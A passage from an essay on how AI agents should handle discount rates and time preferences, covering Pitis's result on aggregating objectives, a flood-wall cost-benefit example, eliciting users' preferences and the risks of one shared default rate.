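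### Rewards that remember

A standard reinforcement-learning agent can't in general combine objectives with different discount factors consistently, because its reward depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis (2023) proves this in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. The objectives could belong to two people who share a household robot, or to one person.

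In his example, an agent chooses at each step between play, which gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

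The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one step of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. The agent has to remember only one extra number for each objective.

The drawback of this consistency is that after ten steps, play has only about 0.3% of the weight of work. If the objectives belong to two people, the impatient one has by then lost nearly all influence. She might have accepted that at the start, when the later steps mattered little to her, but she will still be there when they arrive. As a compromise, Pitis suggests that the agent could either reset the weights every N steps or let the old weights fade gradually as it mixes in the current ones.

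Residents of a block of flats could agree on a repair plan for, say, ten years, and the agent would follow it without reopening the argument every month. When the ten years end, whoever lives there would agree on a new plan. Each plan would still need a minimum standard of repair, because residents who expect to leave in year ten have little reason to fix a roof that will fail in year eleven. The agent should also combine residents' discount rates only for decisions about things they share. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, separates private from common consumption, and the neighbours' discount rates shouldn't affect decisions about a resident's own kitchen.

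### The flood wall

The public analysis should start with the official rate, because officials answer for it, other projects have to pass the same test, and critics know where to object. Suppose the wall costs $1 million now and prevents $5 million of damage in 50 years. The benefit is worth about $1.14 million today at 3%, the lower rate in the American guidance, so the wall passes. It fails at 7%, the higher rate, because the benefit is then worth only about $170,000.

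The system helps most by stating plainly that the choice of rate decides the result. Cropper and colleagues note that the same guidance allows a lower rate as an extra test when a project affects later generations, and the draft could include that test. But the system shouldn't choose 2% because the model favors Stern's view. An official rate can be wrong, and a system that judges it wrong can explain this in the text, where a reader can disagree.

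### What a developer can do

The simplest improvement is to state the time unit and the horizon. Fulay and colleagues use a discount factor, α, that covers five years, so 0.9 means a discount rate of about 2.1% a year. Someone who took it for an annual factor would read it as 11%. Their formula also stops after 30 years, which leaves out part of a young voter's retirement.

Developers should also keep risk and growth separate from pure time preference. The nurse's assistant might use a rate of 4%, made up of 1% for the chance that her pension provider fails, 2% because she expects to be richer later, and 1% for impatience. The first part should shrink if she moves to a safer provider, and the second may need to change if she loses her job. An assistant that stores only the 4% total can't make either correction, and if it also simulates the provider's failure, it counts that risk twice.

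Asking the user is difficult. Some of Arrow's coauthors doubt that laypeople can usefully answer survey questions about "pure time preference". A concrete question should work better. At a return of 4%, saving $200 a month for 30 years would give the nurse roughly $825 a month for the next 20 years. She can say whether she wants that trade, and the assistant can ask again with different sums and the options in a different order. If her answers conflict, it should show her the conflict instead of averaging the answers.

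An agent given the right discount rate may still not apply it. An ordinary program can do the discounting, but the language model still selects which costs to enter. A developer should therefore test the whole system over the horizon it is meant for. For the repair fund, that could mean 30 simulated years, with the same restarts and memory limits as in real use. The developer could move one repair bill from year 2 to year 12 and check whether the agent's decisions change as much as the stated rate implies.

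### One default for millions of people

Many users will never answer the questions, so agents need a default. With a single public default, researchers can check it, and two people in the same position get the same treatment. A modest default rate might also help people who would otherwise end up saving nothing. Leaving the choice to each model doesn't tailor it to users, since the 55-fold spread in the price of an hour's wait came from differences between models, not between users.

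The main objection to a shared default is that its mistakes don't cancel out across users. If ten million people each keep $10,000 with the same assistant, an update that moves 5% of that $100 billion from long-term to short-term investments shifts $5 billion at once. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites early evidence that agents' purchases are more uniform than people's and that model updates can move market shares substantially. It leaves open whether a shared agent can serve varied users without disadvantaging minorities. For example, a default that suits most 35-year-olds would be badly wrong for one who expects to live five more years.

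A shared default also gives the developer a power that no finance ministry has over private savings. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move to trustee-like systems could concentrate decisions in the hands of model providers. That risk seems serious enough to make the shared default a procedure more than a number. The agent would ask first, use an official rate where one applies, and put off any large, irreversible choice until it has an answer. If it must use a number, the developer should publish it with its time unit, let users change it, and announce revisions before they take effect.
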